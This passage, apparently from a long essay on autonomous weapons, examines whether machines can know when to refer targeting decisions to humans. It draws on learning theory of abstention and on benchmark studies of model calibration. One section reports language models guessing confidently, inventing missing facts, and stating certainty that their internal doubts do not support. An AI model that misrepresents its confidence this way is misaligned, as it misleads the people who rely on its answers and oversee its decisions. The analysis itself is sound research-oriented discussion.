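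If a single length separates fishing boats from warships, the drone can avoid every error while referring few vessels. Take 1,000 vessels at random, use 999 as examples, and have the drone judge the remaining one. It has to refer that vessel only if it is the longest fishing boat or the shortest warship of the thousand, and the chance of that is at most 2 in 1,000. An ordinary learner, which must always answer, could call a vessel a warship if it is at least as long as the shortest known warship, and a fishing boat otherwise. It errs only when the remaining vessel is itself the shortest warship, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 1,000. So the learner that is never wrong refers about twice as often as the ordinary one errs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) notes that if people identify each vessel afterwards, the total number of referrals grows only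 with the logarithm of the number of vessels. For the first million vessels, the total is about 28.

Sparrow's premise is false here, because the drone learns from the same examples both how to answer and where it can't. It doesn't need a confidence score to do this. El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that setting a threshold on such a score, though common, is not the best way to decide when to abstain.

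In a different version of the task, the enemy has at most one class of ship, all of the same length, and every vessel of any other length is a fishing boat. An ordinary learner can call every vessel a fishing boat until it sees the hostile length. If all 10,000 lengths are equally common, it is wrong about at most one vessel in 10,000. The learner that must never be wrong does much worse, because any length it hasn't seen might be the hostile one. After 999 examples, if none was hostile, it still has to refer about 90% of vessels.

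El-Yaniv and Wiener's general bounds show the same gap. Let *m* be the number of examples, |*F*| the number of candidate rules and |*X*| the number of possible inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, an ordinary learner's error rate is at most

(ln|*F*| + ln(1/δ)) / *m*,

while the abstention rate of the learner that is never wrong is at most

((ln 2) · min(|*F*|, |*X*|) + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

The first bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, and the second on the number itself. With about 10,000 rules, guaranteeing a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 1,200 examples under the first bound and about 690,000 under the second. El-Yaniv and Wiener used a task like the one with a single hostile length to prove that, in general, the second bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. The boundary task needs far fewer examples because each example rules out many candidate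 boundaries at once.

### Equally hard to answer, unequally hard to doubt

Theorists usually measure how hard a task is to learn by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the candidate rules can give every possible combination of labels. This is 1 for the boundary, because a boundary can make any single vessel a warship or a fishing boat, but no boundary makes a 30-metre vessel a warship and a 70-metre one a fishing boat. It is also 1 for the single hostile length, because two vessels of different lengths cannot both be hostile.

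Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, determined, up to constant factors, how much the option of abstaining reduces a learner's expected penalty in every task with two possible answers. Let *K* be the penalty for a mistake divided by the penalty for an abstention. If *K* is 2 or less, abstaining gives no reduction in the worst case. Above that, it can reduce the expected penalty by a factor of at most *K*/2, which is 500 when a mistake is penalised as heavily as 1,000 referrals. The reduction factor is proportional to *K* for the boundary, but for the single hostile length it is less than 2 once the learner has about 1,000 examples.

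Sparrow's argument depends on the claim that a system unreliable at one task is unreliable at any other equally complex task. Jiang's result is a counterexample if complexity is measured by VC dimension, because two tasks that are equally hard to answer can differ enormously in how hard it is to learn when not to answer. But the result is no general reason to trust referral, because the hard cases of war often resemble the single hostile length, with exceptions such as the wounded man behind the wall scattered among cases that look ordinary.

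Taking more measurements can make learning harder. Suppose the drone also measures speed, and the warships fill some rectangle on a chart of length against speed. Kivinen (1995), in *Learning reliably and with one-sided error*, proved that no finite number of examples is enough to learn rectangles reliably and usefully. Jiang shows that the task becomes possible again if mistakes carry a finite penalty, but that the option to abstain then improves the worst case by only a constant factor, however large the penalty is.

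El-Yaniv and Wiener give a starker case, in which a straight line on the chart separates warships from fishing boats and the two groups lie on arcs that bulge towards each other. However many examples the learner has seen, a new vessel almost always lies between two known ones on its arc, slightly closer to the other group. Some line that fits all the examples then puts it on the wrong side, so the learner has to refer almost every new vessel. They also point out that the region where a learner can safely answer may have a more complicated shape than any of the rules it is choosing between. Each rule here is a single straight line, but the region where all the lines that fit the examples agree can have many sides, and more as examples accumulate. Sparrow's premise therefore understates the difficulty of this task, because deciding when to answer takes a more complex rule than telling the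 two groups apart.

The arcs are an unlucky arrangement. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that if the vessels instead form a few bell-shaped clusters on the chart, the share of referrals shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. To rely on this result, a designer would have to know which arrangement the vessels form, and an enemy would have reason to create the unlucky one.

Requiring a learner never to be wrong in either direction is also more than a weapon needs. In the task with one hostile length, the ordinary learner's only mistakes are letting warships go. For the rectangle, a drone could attack only inside the smallest rectangle that contains all the known warships. It would never attack a fishing boat, and after 999 random examples it would wrongly spare at most 0.4% of vessels. The Harpy munition similarly attacks only radars whose signatures are in its library. This approach doesn't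 help with the arcs, where a drone that refuses to risk a wrongful attack can attack almost nothing new. It also protects civilians only if the true rule is a rectangle. A hospital ship with a typical warship's length and speed would fall inside the drone's rectangle and be attacked.

### When the enemy chooses the order

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, drop the assumption that the vessels arrive at random and let an opponent choose every input. With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner must never give an inaccurate answer and must answer "I don't know" only a limited number of times. It receives the right answer each time it abstains, as a weapon would after a referral.

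Their example is a bar with 20 regular customers. One of them, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two are. More than a million different groups of customers could turn up, but there are only 380 ways to choose a troublemaker and a peacemaker. When the pairs she hasn't ruled out imply different outcomes, the owner answers "I don't know", waits to see what happens, and rules out at least one pair. So she answers "I don't know" fewer than 380 times, whatever groups turn up.

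Under these conditions, the drone may need many referrals to learn the boundary that was easy to learn from random vessels. An opponent can send a vessel of one centimetre, then two, then three, and so on. Each time, the drone cannot rule out that the boundary lies at that size, so it may have to refer 10,000 vessels if the boundary is near the top of the range. A learner that is allowed mistakes can always give the answer that more of the remaining possible boundaries support. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those boundaries, so the learner makes at most 13 mistakes.

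Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) study cases between these extremes in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. If the drone is allowed one mistake, it can answer when all but 100 or fewer of the surviving boundaries agree, and refer otherwise. Each referral then eliminates more than 100 boundaries, and the one mistake leaves at most 100, so about 200 referrals are always enough. The people who deploy the drone have to decide whether to accept one wrong attack in exchange for 9,800 fewer referrals.

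Li and colleagues also give a task in which the two kinds of learner differ exponentially. Suppose a target is lawful only if certain conditions all hold, and the learner has a list of *n* yes-or-no conditions but doesn't know which of them matter. A learner that answers "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, while one that must never be wrong may have to abstain on the order of 2^(*n*/2) times. With 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with about a million abstentions. Each mistake is a failure to attack a lawful target, so if holding fire is tolerable, a learner can avoid every wrongful attack without referring a million decisions to a human.

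### Bad labels and missing rules

Most of these guarantees assume that the true rule is among the candidates and that every label is correct. Suppose someone mislabels a 45-metre fishing boat as a warship, and the longest boat labelled as a fishing boat in the drone's training examples is 40 metres. Every boundary that still fits the labels then lies between 40 and 45 metres, so the drone will attack a 50-metre fishing boat without referring the decision to a human. The program can't detect that something is wrong until it receives an example that none of these boundaries fits, such as a correctly labelled 50-metre fishing boat.

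Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, show how to restore some reliability when the human sometimes errs. Their learner can ask the human to compare two cases as well as to label one. In their medical example, a doctor says which of two photographed patients looks healthier. For certain families of rules, if the human's answers are right more often than not by a fixed margin, then with high probability the learner makes no mistakes. They also give a simple task that no finite number of labels alone would solve, even if every label were right.

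Comparisons might suit moral questions, since officers may agree that one attack would be worse than another while disagreeing about whether either is excessive. But the method assumes that all cases lie on a single scale and that a best rule divides that scale. It also requires the officers' errors to be scattered, so it fails if they share a prejudice.

The guarantee is weaker if no candidate rule is perfect. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, prove that a learner free to abstain can, under certain conditions, match the best rule available to it while abstaining on a shrinking share of cases, though that rule may still be bad. Rivest and Sloan dealt with complicated rules by having a teacher break them into parts. In their example, the American tax definition of a dependant, the learner is taught "my child or my parent" before the whole definition. An army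 could likewise teach "armed" and "unable to fight" before "lawful target". But this needs a teacher who knows the parts and can label examples of each, and nobody has broken "excessive" harm into such parts.

A recent theorem about language models comes closer to directly supporting Sparrow's premise. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a program that must learn to detect a model's false statements from examples of correct statements alone. The paper proves that this is as hard as identifying exactly which statements are correct, so it can be harder than producing correct ones. If the program also sees false statements labelled as false, detection is always possible eventually, though the theorem sets no limit on how many examples it takes. This is an argument for using a weapon's own mistakes, where an army has a record of them,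 to train the trigger that refers decisions to a human.

### Vessels unlike the examples

A distribution shift occurs when the vessels a drone meets in use differ from those it learned from. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) gave the first substantial guarantees for a learner facing inputs of any kind, including ones chosen by an enemy with full knowledge of the program. Under these guarantees, the learner makes few errors on the new inputs and rarely abstains on inputs like the old ones.

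To achieve this, the learner has to see the new inputs as a batch, without labels, before it answers. Suppose warships occupy one unknown range of lengths, fishing boats are either shorter or longer, and the drone's examples include no vessels between 70.0 and 70.4 metres. If the drone had to judge vessels one at a time, it would have to either refer every length it hadn't seen, including much ordinary traffic, or guess, which the enemy could exploit. In a batch, a hundred vessels of 70.2 metres would stand out, because ordinary traffic would rarely include so many in such a narrow range. The drone could refer those and judge the rest itself. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that a learner must be able to abstain and see the inputs in advance to have a guarantee against arbitrary inputs.

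*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) bounds the average loss of a learner that may abstain, counting a mistake as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of α. If an enemy alters a fraction γ of the inputs, the average loss is at most γα plus a term that shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the VC dimension and *n* the number of examples. The loss would be about the same if the learner had been told which inputs were altered. So an enemy gains little by trying to make the drone err, but he can make it refer every vessel he alters. If he alters enough of them, the operator has no time for the cases that are really hard.

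A weapon usually has to decide about one target before it sees the next, and theorists have made rapid progress since 2023 on learning with abstention in this setting. In their model, each input either comes at random from ordinary traffic or is injected by an enemy, and the learner is not told which. Abstaining on an injected input is not penalized. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) removes an earlier requirement that the learner know in advance what ordinary traffic looks like. Montasser explains in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) that without this knowledge, there are tasks of VC dimension 1 in which every learner makes at least on the order of √*T* mistakes or √*T* needless abstentions over *T* inputs. For a million inputs, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes or 1,000 needless abstentions.

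Montasser's own algorithm also drops the assumption that a perfect rule exists. It works with pairs of rules called brackets. For the drone, a bracket might be the boundaries 58 and 62 metres, and the corresponding policy answers where the two agree and abstains between them. The algorithm keeps many such policies and chooses among them at random, giving less weight to those that have been wrong. Over *T* inputs, it can limit needless abstentions and mistakes beyond those of the best single rule to about *T*^(2/3) each, or 10,000 for a million inputs, ignoring factors that depend on the task.

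Those figures are far from the 0.1% that Chow's rule required, and the feedback the learner needs would be hard to obtain. In Montasser's main model, the learner receives the right answer after every input. In a second version, it receives the right answer only when it answers. The reverse is true of a weapon that refers hard cases, which gets a response from a human when it abstains and often gets no feedback after it attacks.

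A learner can instead approve or reject a whole area. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) describes learners that examine unlabelled inputs from the new setting and either certify that a classifier will perform well there or decline to. If almost none of the vessels in the new sea fall in the gap between 58.2 and 61.5 metres, every surviving boundary gives almost the same answers there, and the drone is safe to use. Montasser reports that later work proved this all-or-nothing model equivalent to the one Goldwasser and colleagues proposed for abstaining on single inputs. The all-or-nothing model could give a commander a mathematical basis for keeping a weapon out of a city, without relying on the weapon's confidence in any particular case.

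All this applies when the mixture of vessels changes but the correct rule for classifying them does not. If the local fishermen buy 65-metre trawlers, the boundary moves. The drone has seen many 65-metre warships and its rules all agree, so it attacks without referring the decision to a human. Nothing in the unlabelled data would have revealed the change. In war, the right answer about an identical-looking target can also change overnight, for instance when a ceasefire begins or a bridge loses military importance.

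Detecting a kind of object that was absent from training is harder still. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that in several settings no learner can do it reliably, though they add that some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice. For example, if hospital ships were absent from training and length is the only measurement, no program can flag a 70-metre hospital ship without also flagging a 70-metre warship. Detecting a 95-metre hospital ship would be easy if no warship were longer than 80 metres.

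Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard. The usual standard requires a single number of examples that is enough whatever the world is like, while theirs lets the number depend on the world. This is encouraging in theory, but a designer who doesn't know which world he is in cannot tell when the machine has seen enough. Sparrow's claim thus still holds for novelties that look familiar, but it holds because the sensors don't carry the information, so a human with the same sensor picture would fail too.

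### Asking for help when mistakes are final

Ordinary learning theory lets a learner make mistakes as long as they become rare, which doesn't help if a single mistake is irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses a machine that can ask a human mentor what to do, and includes autonomous weapons with a human operator among its intended applications.

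At each step *t*, the machine observes an input *x*ₜ and either chooses an action *y*ₜ or asks the mentor. A payoff μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) between 0 and 1 gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of the payoffs. If π is the mentor's policy, the machine's regret over *T* steps is

*R*_T = ∏ μₜ(*x*ₜ, π(*x*ₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ),

which is how much likelier the mentor would have been to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues want this to approach zero as *T* grows, while the machine asks about a smaller and smaller share of inputs.

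Their first theorem is negative. Without further restrictions, any machine that asks about a vanishing share of inputs will, in some worlds, have regret approaching 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. To prove this, they divide a line into many short sections and make the right action in each independent of the others. The machine asks too rarely to cover most sections, so it has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks accumulate. If each carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a machine that guesses wrong 5,000 times has less than a 1% chance of avoiding one. Sparrow's conclusion holds completely in a world like this, where there is no pattern to learn.

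The second theorem is positive, but it needs more assumptions. The mentor must follow a fixed policy from a known family that is simple enough to learn. For the drone, that could be the family of all boundaries, provided that the enemy cannot concentrate the vessels too narrowly. There must also be what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, meaning that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. Formally, for some constant *L* and any two inputs *x* and *x′*,

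|μₜ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μₜ(*x*, π(*x′*))| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x′*‖,

where ‖*x* − *x′*‖ is the distance between them.

The algorithm has two parts. One chooses among candidate policies, giving more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers, and asks occasional random questions to keep learning. The other makes the machine ask when the situation is unfamiliar. If the chosen policy recommends attacking a 64-metre vessel, the machine finds the vessel closest in length that the mentor has said to attack. If that one was 63.9 metres long, the machine attacks. If it was 75 metres, the machine asks. Because the first part keeps mistakes rare and the second limits the harm from each, both the machine's regret and the share of cases in which it asks approach zero. The second part only has to measure the distance to a known case, which is much simpler than making the decision and doesn't require the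 machine to assess its own judgement.

How quickly this happens depends on *n*, the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks like *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) and the number of questions grows like *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). With one measurement and a million decisions, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten measurements, they give a regret of about 0.5 and 720,000 questions, so the machine would ask about most of its decisions and still be guaranteed almost nothing. Bringing that regret figure down to 0.01 would take 10⁴² decisions. A camera image contains far more than ten measurements, although a good summary of it might not.

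The 2024 theorem compares the machine and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, but an action may also determine which situations come next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to that case. In one example, a machine must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent loss. The machine can't find out which is which on its own without risking the permanent loss, but a mentor can point to the right one. Under similar assumptions, the machine's average performance approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. The machine may do no better than the mentor, and the mentor must be available to answer whenever it asks.

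The assumption of local generalisation fails most seriously in battle. In the drone example, a fishing boat of 59.99 metres and a warship of 60 metres are almost the same length, but only attacking the fishing boat is a catastrophe. The earlier learner, which refers everything in the gap, can handle this because it relies on there being only one boundary. The general algorithm can't rely on that. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalisation or some assumption in its place, the machine may have to make no mistakes, which is impossible even for some simple families of policies.

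They point out that the distance need not be physical, as long as the situations can be described so that similar cases call for similar actions. For the unconscious soldier behind the wall, that description would have to place him far from the ambushers who lie in the same position, so that the weapon would classify him as unfamiliar and refer the decision to a human.

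## How well machine confidence tracks machine error in tests

Engineers have used photographs, exam questions, mathematical problems and predictions of public events to test how reliably a machine's confidence falls when it is wrong. In most of these tests, machines were more confident when right than when wrong, but the confidence percentages they gave were often much higher than their actual accuracy.

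### What a confidence score can get right

Suppose three programs each decide whether there is a tank in each of 1,000 aerial photographs, and each is right about 900 of them. Program A is 90% confident in every answer. Programs B and C give the same answers as each other, but with different confidence:

| Photographs | Right answers | B's confidence | C's confidence | Gap between C's confidence and its accuracy |
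|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 594 (99%) | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| 200 | 180 (90%) | 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 130 | 91 (70%) | 70% | 97% | 27 points |
| 70 | 35 (50%) | 50% | 95% | 45 points |

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration, in which confidence always matches the share of right answers, as

P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p*,

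where *Ŷ* is the program's answer, *Y* the right answer and *P̂* the program's confidence. Testers can't check every value of *p*, so they sort the answers into bands of similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) · |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|.

Here *n* is the number of answers, |*B*ₘ| is the number in band *m*, acc(*B*ₘ) is the share of answers in the band that are right, and conf(*B*ₘ) is the average confidence of all answers in the band. For program C, the sum is 0.6 × 0.009 + 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.13 × 0.27 + 0.07 × 0.45 = 0.09. Programs A and B both have an ECE of zero. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give a measure of the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any band, which is 45 percentage points for C.

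Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a program like A, which always reports the overall rate, is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Program A scores 0.5, and Programs B and C both score 0.87 because they rank the photographs in the same order of confidence.

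That order determines how much an army gains by referring cases. If B decides all 1,000 photographs, it gets 10% wrong. If it refers the 70 it is least sure of, it gets 7% of the rest wrong. Referring 200 cuts the error rate to about 3%, and referring 400 to 1%. If A refers 400, it can only choose them at random, so it still gets about 10% of the remaining 600 wrong.

Program C could do as well as B, but only if its designers set the threshold from test results. If they trust its stated percentages and have it refer every photograph below 95%, it will refer none, whereas B would refer 400. Under the earlier example of Chow's rule, where a machine should refer any case with more than a 0.1% chance of error, even B would have to refer all 1,000.

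Testers often report a third measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The measure combines accuracy, calibration and discrimination, so it is hard to interpret on its own. B scores 0.069, A 0.090 and C 0.094, so C ranks last even though it would make a good trigger and A a useless one.

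### Where an image classifier's confidence comes from

A neural network that classifies images calculates a raw score for each category, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If *z*ₖ is the score for category *k*, its probability is

exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

If the network gives a score of 3 for "tank" and 0 for "not a tank", its confidence that it has found a tank is 95%. The formula that converts scores into confidence doesn't guarantee that the network is right in 95% of such cases.

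Guo and colleagues found that a neural network's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy. Research from 2005 had shown that the networks of the time were usually well calibrated on questions with two possible answers. By 2017, networks were much larger and more accurate, but their confidence had risen faster than their accuracy. When a 110-layer network sorted small photographs into 100 categories, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, called the expected calibration error (ECE), was 16.5%.

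Their explanation is that training continues to reward confidence after the network has learned to classify almost all of its training images correctly. The network can then improve its training score only by raising the probabilities of answers that are already right. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

The remedy they recommend, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number *T* before applying the formula. With *T* at 2, the 95% confidence in the tank becomes 82%. Engineers choose the *T* that gives the best probabilities on labelled images kept out of training. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

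Temperature scaling never changes the network's answer, and with only two categories it leaves the ranking of cases by confidence unchanged. It could bring C's confidence closer to B's, which would help designers who read the percentages literally, but it could not help A. If a manufacturer reports that recalibration has cut a weapon's expected calibration error (ECE) to 1%, that therefore doesn't show that the weapon can detect more of its mistakes.

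### Pictures unlike the training data

The labelled images that engineers use for recalibration usually come from the same source as the training images, but a weapon's targets may not. Ovadia and colleagues tested how this kind of mismatch, called distribution shift, affects confidence. They distorted two standard collections of photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity, and compared several methods of estimating confidence.

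Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, with every method tested. On one of the collections, the median expected calibration error (ECE) across the distorted versions was 12.7% for an ordinary network and 4.9% after temperature scaling. In the quarter of distorted versions with the highest ECE for each method, it was at least 28.8% and 18.0% respectively. In a separate test on online advertising data, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no correction once the data had shifted.

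The most robust method was an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. The ensemble averages their probabilities, so its confidence drops when they disagree. Its median ECE on the distorted photographs was 3.7%, and in the most affected quarter it was at least 11.0%. Five networks gave most of the benefit, which matters for a weapon with limited computing power. But because the networks all learn from the same data, an ensemble can still be confidently wrong about something missing from that data.

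Some of the test inputs came from categories that the networks had not learned. With most methods, networks trained to recognise handwritten digits gave confident answers when shown pictures that contained no digits. In another test, networks that had learned to identify ten kinds of bacteria from their DNA were also given sequences from sixty other kinds. Even with the best method, answers given with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. A drone trained on tanks, lorries and buses could be similarly confident about a kind of vehicle it had never seen. Its confidence would depend on its sensors and training, so a tester would have to measure it on that drone.

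A designer can try to detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far they are from the training data. Before classifying a photograph, a network converts it into a long list of numbers that summarises the content, and software can compare that list with the lists for the training photographs. But training leads the network to discard details that do not help it separate the categories. If the wrapper of a field dressing never made a difference in training, the list for the unconscious soldier behind the wall may be almost identical to the lists for ambushers, in which case the software would treat him as familiar.

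A hospital may also receive patients unlike those in its records. According to its subtitle, *Trust Issues* (2020) found that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect such cases in tables of medical data. This result and the bacteria test partly support Sparrow, because they suggest that a machine's confidence is least trustworthy in unfamiliar situations, where a weapon most needs to refer the decision to a human.

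### What a language model can report about its own answers

Language models offer more ways to estimate confidence than image classifiers do, because people can also question them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied two methods. In the first, the model answers a question, then reads its answer and gives a probability that it is true. In the second, researchers attach a small classifier to the model's internal activity and train it to predict what share of the model's answers to a question will be right. With suitable prompts, larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities under the first method.

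Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This catches guesses that vary, but it can miss a mistake the model makes consistently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong, and anyone who compared them could have recognised them as guesses. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered two or three in each of ten attempts, although the right answer is one.

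Kalai and colleagues explain why training may first produce good calibration and then damage it. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. If it consistently gave too much probability to the continuations it rated most likely, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the bias. Later stages instead teach the model to give useful answers. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage and less well calibrated after later reinforcement learning.

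The later stages of training make a model's confidence less reliable, partly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores better on average by guessing, even when it has only about one chance in 365 of being right, as with a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". People who rate answers during training add to the problem because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

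The proposed remedy is to include a confidence target *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. For a weapon that should refer whenever its chance of error exceeds 0.1%, the target would be 99.9% and a wrong answer would cost 999 points.

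Such a rule removes the incentive to guess, but it works only if the model is more confident in its good answers than in its bad ones. A model like program A would answer either every question or none, whatever the target. The model also has to act on the target, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) warns in its title that a model may abstain without following the threshold it was given.

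### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models decline to answer when they should. It used 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. Some rest on a false assumption, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, someone might ask how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers also took solvable mathematics and science problems and deleted the information needed to solve them.

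Models identified nearly all the questions as unanswerable in one set about things nobody knows, but almost none in a set of medical questions that lacked essential details. Larger models did little better than small ones. A weapon would often face questions like the medical ones, where the answer depends on a missing fact and nothing in the wording shows that it is missing.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions solved more problems but abstained 24% less often on average, including in mathematics and science, where they had the most training. When a question lacked a necessary fact, they often invented it. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate, but its ability to abstain stayed the same or got worse.

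The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were absent from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that the internal activity of reasoning models contains information about whether a problem can be solved, even when the model answers it anyway. Designers can therefore base a trigger on the reasoning or the internal activity instead of the confident answer.

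A trigger based on doubts in a model's reasoning can refer too many decisions. When Kirichenko's team counted such doubts as abstentions, they also picked up more questions that the model should have answered, especially with a model whose training encouraged it to stop and reconsider. In a weapon, these would be needless referrals. A probe of internal activity has to learn from examples that people have labelled. It may learn a feature that merely accompanied errors in those examples, such as unusual wording, and fail where that feature is absent.

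AbstentionBench also has limits. Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and it was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had labelled. The systems tested, which included GPT-4o and o1, are several generations old as of late 2026.

### The newest models

Later tests suggest better models can give better confidence estimates. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each question had four options, so a model that always guessed and reported 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875.

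The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and it gave nearly all its answers with confidence close to 25% or above 80%. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did better with standard or high reasoning than with low.

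ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but a model can also lower it just by getting more answers right. Consider two perfectly calibrated models that give every answer the same confidence. One that is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 0.21. So some of the advantage of the larger models may come from knowing more, without any improvement in judging what they know.

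The volunteer's result is more informative. The volunteer was right about 70% of the time, so a score of 0.105 required much higher confidence in the right answers than in the wrong ones. But many of the hard questions were easy to recognise as hard. For example, anyone can tell that they don't know the colour of a kiosk they have never seen, and the best models also reported low confidence on such questions. The test gives less evidence about hard questions that look easy.

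The two tests measured different behaviour in different models, which may explain why their results on reasoning seem to conflict. AbstentionBench tested whether a model would decline to answer when it was not asked for its confidence, while ConfidenceBench required a confidence percentage every time. A model might report 30% confidence when asked and still give a definite answer when not asked. A designer who wants to use a language model's confidence to trigger referral to a human should therefore have the software request it in every case.

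Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a recent model on much harder material in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving. It gave a probability for each, then attempted them. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mainly because they had already been solved or their statements were faulty. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, with proofs checked by computer.

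| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine open problems, but its probabilities implied that it would solve about 54. It gave itself an average 62% chance of success and succeeded 10% of the time, and its ECE was 0.51. Its Brier score would have been better if it had given every problem a 50% chance. Khaitan and colleagues say that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible way of reducing a problem to a simpler one for a complete proof. It did this with the problem to which it gave a 90% chance, and the simpler problem turned out to be unsolved too.

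Its AUROC was nevertheless 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. These figures are imprecise because it solved only nine problems in total, and the researchers learned nothing about problems the model would have rated below 50%. Still, the estimates could help a mathematician choose which problems to give it first.

This result does not fit the strong reading of Sparrow's objection, that a machine cannot usefully detect its own likely errors at all, but it does little to challenge the weak reading. A weapon whose confidence behaved like this could rank its decisions by how likely they were to be right better than chance, but no range of confidence would justify letting it act alone.

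A single attempt at each problem also reveals little about whether a particular estimate was right, because a task with a 20% chance of success will usually fail. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, has each model attempt the same task repeatedly, so that its predicted chance of success can be compared with how often it succeeds. A weapons tester could do the same in a simulator by varying the light, angle and movement in one scene.

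### Forecasts that events can settle

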